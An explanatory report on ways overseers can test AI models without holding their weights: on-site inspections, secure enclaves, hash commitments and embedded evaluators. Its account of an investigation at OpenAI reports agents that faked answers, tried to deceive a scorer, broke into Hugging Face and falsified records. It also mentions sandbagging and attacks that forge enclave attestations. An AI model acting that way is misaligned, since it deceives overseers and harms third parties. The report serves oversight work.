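For an on-site inspection, the overseer and the developer first agree on the questions the inspection should answer. The developer then prepares machines that can reach the model but can't send files out, and the inspectors run their tests on them under supervision. Before the inspectors leave, the developer checks their notes for secrets they don't need. Inspectors can follow up a surprising result by asking for a log or talking to an engineer, which is easier on site than with any remote method.

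Chemical inspectors have worked under similar limits since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspected state may use "managed access" to protect secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for substances on the treaty's lists. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't breaking the treaty.

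An AI developer could likewise hide its customers' data and let inspectors choose which servers to check. If it secretly ran a different model on 5% of its servers, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those servers.

The comparison has limits. A banned chemical is the same substance in every factory, so inspectors can identify it fairly clearly from a sample, but there is no agreed list of internal features that make a model dangerous. No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access is also untested in the kind of dispute it was designed for.

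### A research interface

With a research interface, the overseer sends instructions to the developer's server, such as to record the activations at one layer or train the model on some examples. The server runs them and returns the results. This gives the overseer most of the white-box access it needs to look for hidden objectives or abilities.

The amount of data a developer would have to send depends on what the overseer requests. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and each produces 7,168 numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. For 100 transcripts of 1,000 fragments each, one layer's activations take up about 1.4 gigabytes, which would take 24 minutes to send at one megabyte per second. All 61 layers would take about a day. The developer could instead run the overseer's lie-detecting probe on its own server and return 100 scores, one per transcript. This would reveal much less about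 the model, but the overseer couldn't examine the activations behind an odd score.

Outsiders have studied a developer's training data in a similar way. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how the nonprofit used its PySyft software to investigate a non-public dataset that the research group EleutherAI kept on its own servers. The project aimed to show that the method worked, so it offers little evidence of how much risk such a test would find.

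Fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, so developers may prefer to do it themselves. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It then invited outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. The assessors didn't have to repeat the work, but they had to judge training that OpenAI had run.

### How does a secure enclave work?

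A secure enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. This lets an overseer keep test questions secret from the developer, which an ordinary API does not. A developer that sees the questions might train on them, perhaps by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has no privacy.

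The manufacturer builds a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads and signs the list. The signed list is called an attestation. The overseer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it has already reviewed. It also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. If these checks pass, the overseer sends its tests over an encrypted connection, so only that enclave can read them.

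OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used nothing secret. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

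The first trial in which both sides kept secrets came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested one of Google's Gemini models this way. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

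The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) identifies several weaknesses. Google's inference code contained proprietary parts that the evaluators could neither inspect nor check automatically, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

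The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small 2025 model that ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 needs about 16 such chips. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many chips to future work, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. The trial also tested the model only through questions and answers. An enclave could run white-box tests too, but this trial mainly showed that the questions could stay secret.

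An enclave also protects less well against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, which would let an attacker forge attestations. In the Gemini trial, the developer owned both the model and the building, so it had the physical access such an attack requires. Moving the enclave to the overseer's building would give the overseer that access instead, and it could use the same attack to get the weights. A cloud company that neither side controls would be a better host.

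### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can commit to a model by giving the overseer a hash of its weights before the inspection. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. If the developer later claims that the overseer tested some other version, the two can compare hashes.

A matching hash proves only that the weights are identical. The developer could still switch off a classifier or change the hidden instructions it puts before each customer's question, so it should commit to those as well. Compressing the weights to save memory changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same, so a different hash doesn't necessarily mean cheating. The developer therefore needs to commit to each version it serves, and the overseer has to decide which changes require a new test.

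The hash also has to come from the weights loaded on the live servers, not from a stored file. To ensure this, those servers could run inside enclaves that attest to the loaded weights, or inspectors could visit and check servers at random.

A zero-knowledge proof could show which model gave an answer without needing an inspector or a trusted chip. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, runs the model on an input and produces a proof that those weights gave that output. The overseer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

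Producing these proofs is very slow. The system in Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which the same chip could run normally in about a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, each run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours to prove, and 1,000 tests would take more than two years on one chip, even if the chip had enough memory. Newer systems may be faster, but there seems to be no public proof for a model of that size. For now, an overseer might use such proofs for a few spot checks of smaller models.

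### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 secret software flaws and wants to know how many of them a model can exploit when it doesn't refuse. The developer won't hand over the weights. An inspection could go like this:

1. The developer gives the overseer dated hashes of the version without refusals and of the version it will sell, along with a record of how it made one from the other.
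2. They start an enclave at an independent cloud company, and each of them checks the attestation.
3. The overseer writes its test program using a mock model, a fake that accepts the same commands. Each side then reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if the software guarantees that those passages can't send data out.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the overseer uploads the encrypted tests. The enclave computes the weights' hash and stops if it differs from the one in step 1.
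5. Both sides approve the run. The enclave releases only the number of flaws the model exploited, signs that result and erases everything else.
6. A month after release, the overseer picks some of the developer's live servers at random and checks their weights against the hash of the version for sale.

Limiting the output protects the developer well. A number between 0 and 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion, so an overseer that hid code in its program to smuggle out the weights would need hundreds of billions of runs. If the two sides instead agreed to release the model's full answers, the overseer could collect material for distillation or working attacks.

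Secret tests also create a risk for the developer. An intelligence agency could include software it wants to break into among the 1,000 cases, and the developer couldn't tell. The agency would learn little from a total score, but if it received the model's full answers, it could use the safety inspection to build cyberweapons. The developer should therefore insist on releasing only limited results, such as a total score, or have someone it trusts check a random sample of the tests.

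The developer has other ways to cheat. Unchecked parts of its inference code could detect the test and make the model perform worse. The model might also deliberately underperform without such code. A hash can't reveal this, or show whether the developer is keeping a stronger model for itself. An overseer worried about internal models still needs access to computing records and staff.

An enclave could also ease the dispute over the European Commission's power to make developers stop logging its access, because developers couldn't read the Commission's tests even if they kept logs.

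### What did METR learn at OpenAI?

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of on-site access so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

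They read material that no outsider could have obtained through an API, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. This helped them explain the attack. Many agents had been given impossible hacking tasks and had found a way to fake the answers. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some broke into Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, mostly as small experiments.

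More time and data changed the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a broader search. The researchers realised only then that a name they had taken for a stage of the agents' project belonged to an agent coordinating hundreds of others.

Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would have had trouble faking two large sets of records that matched so closely.

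OpenAI still controlled much of what the researchers could see and publish. It chose the dates they could examine, which excluded unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May and a break-in to its own systems that continued after 13 July. The researchers could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. It had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too. The team said OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

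The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their analysis. The transcripts were too long to read, so they used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies from the agents but couldn't rule them out. Using a competitor's model would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to that competitor. An open-weight model running on a machine in OpenAI's office would have avoided both problems, though its analysis might have been worse.

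### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. METR had already tried a less extensive arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

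Anthropic announced its first arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need permission to publish, while METR is at the highest level. OpenAI signed the agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms, which are most detailed for Apollo.

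| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Kept back | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
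| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic withholds architectural details from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when they matter enough. METR keeps its team's work from the rest of its staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

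OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which an ordinary auditor would check first.

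Even a generous access agreement depends on staff feeling free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI denied this.

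### What objections remain?

An overseer who inspects a model without holding a copy depends on the developer's hardware. The developer can slow the machines down, end the visit or show a different model. An independent cloud host, commitments and random checks make such cheating harder but don't rule it out.

An overseer's nationality is a problem mainly during on-site inspections, because showing weights to a foreigner may count as a deemed export. With an enclave, a foreign overseer sees only a few agreed results. That wouldn't help against an order like the one in June, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution. It lets a state reject individual inspectors when it first receives their names, but not once it has notice of a challenge inspection. Governments could similarly approve a list of AI inspectors in advance,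 so that a developer couldn't use a licence delay to avoid an urgent inspection.

Independence is harder to protect because developers choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluation team.

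Evaluators can feel this pressure even without payment. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but its researchers acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

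Inspection can also be too slow. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that one developer had given outside evaluators at most two to three weeks of continuous access before a release. Models that top Epoch AI's index have typically stayed at the top for about seven weeks, while Apollo's assignment lasts four months. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November.

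Embedded evaluators avoid some of this delay because they can start before a model is finished, but they may still have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. With enclaves, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort, rather than computing time. An overseer could settle much of that work once with each developer, before there is a particular model to inspect.
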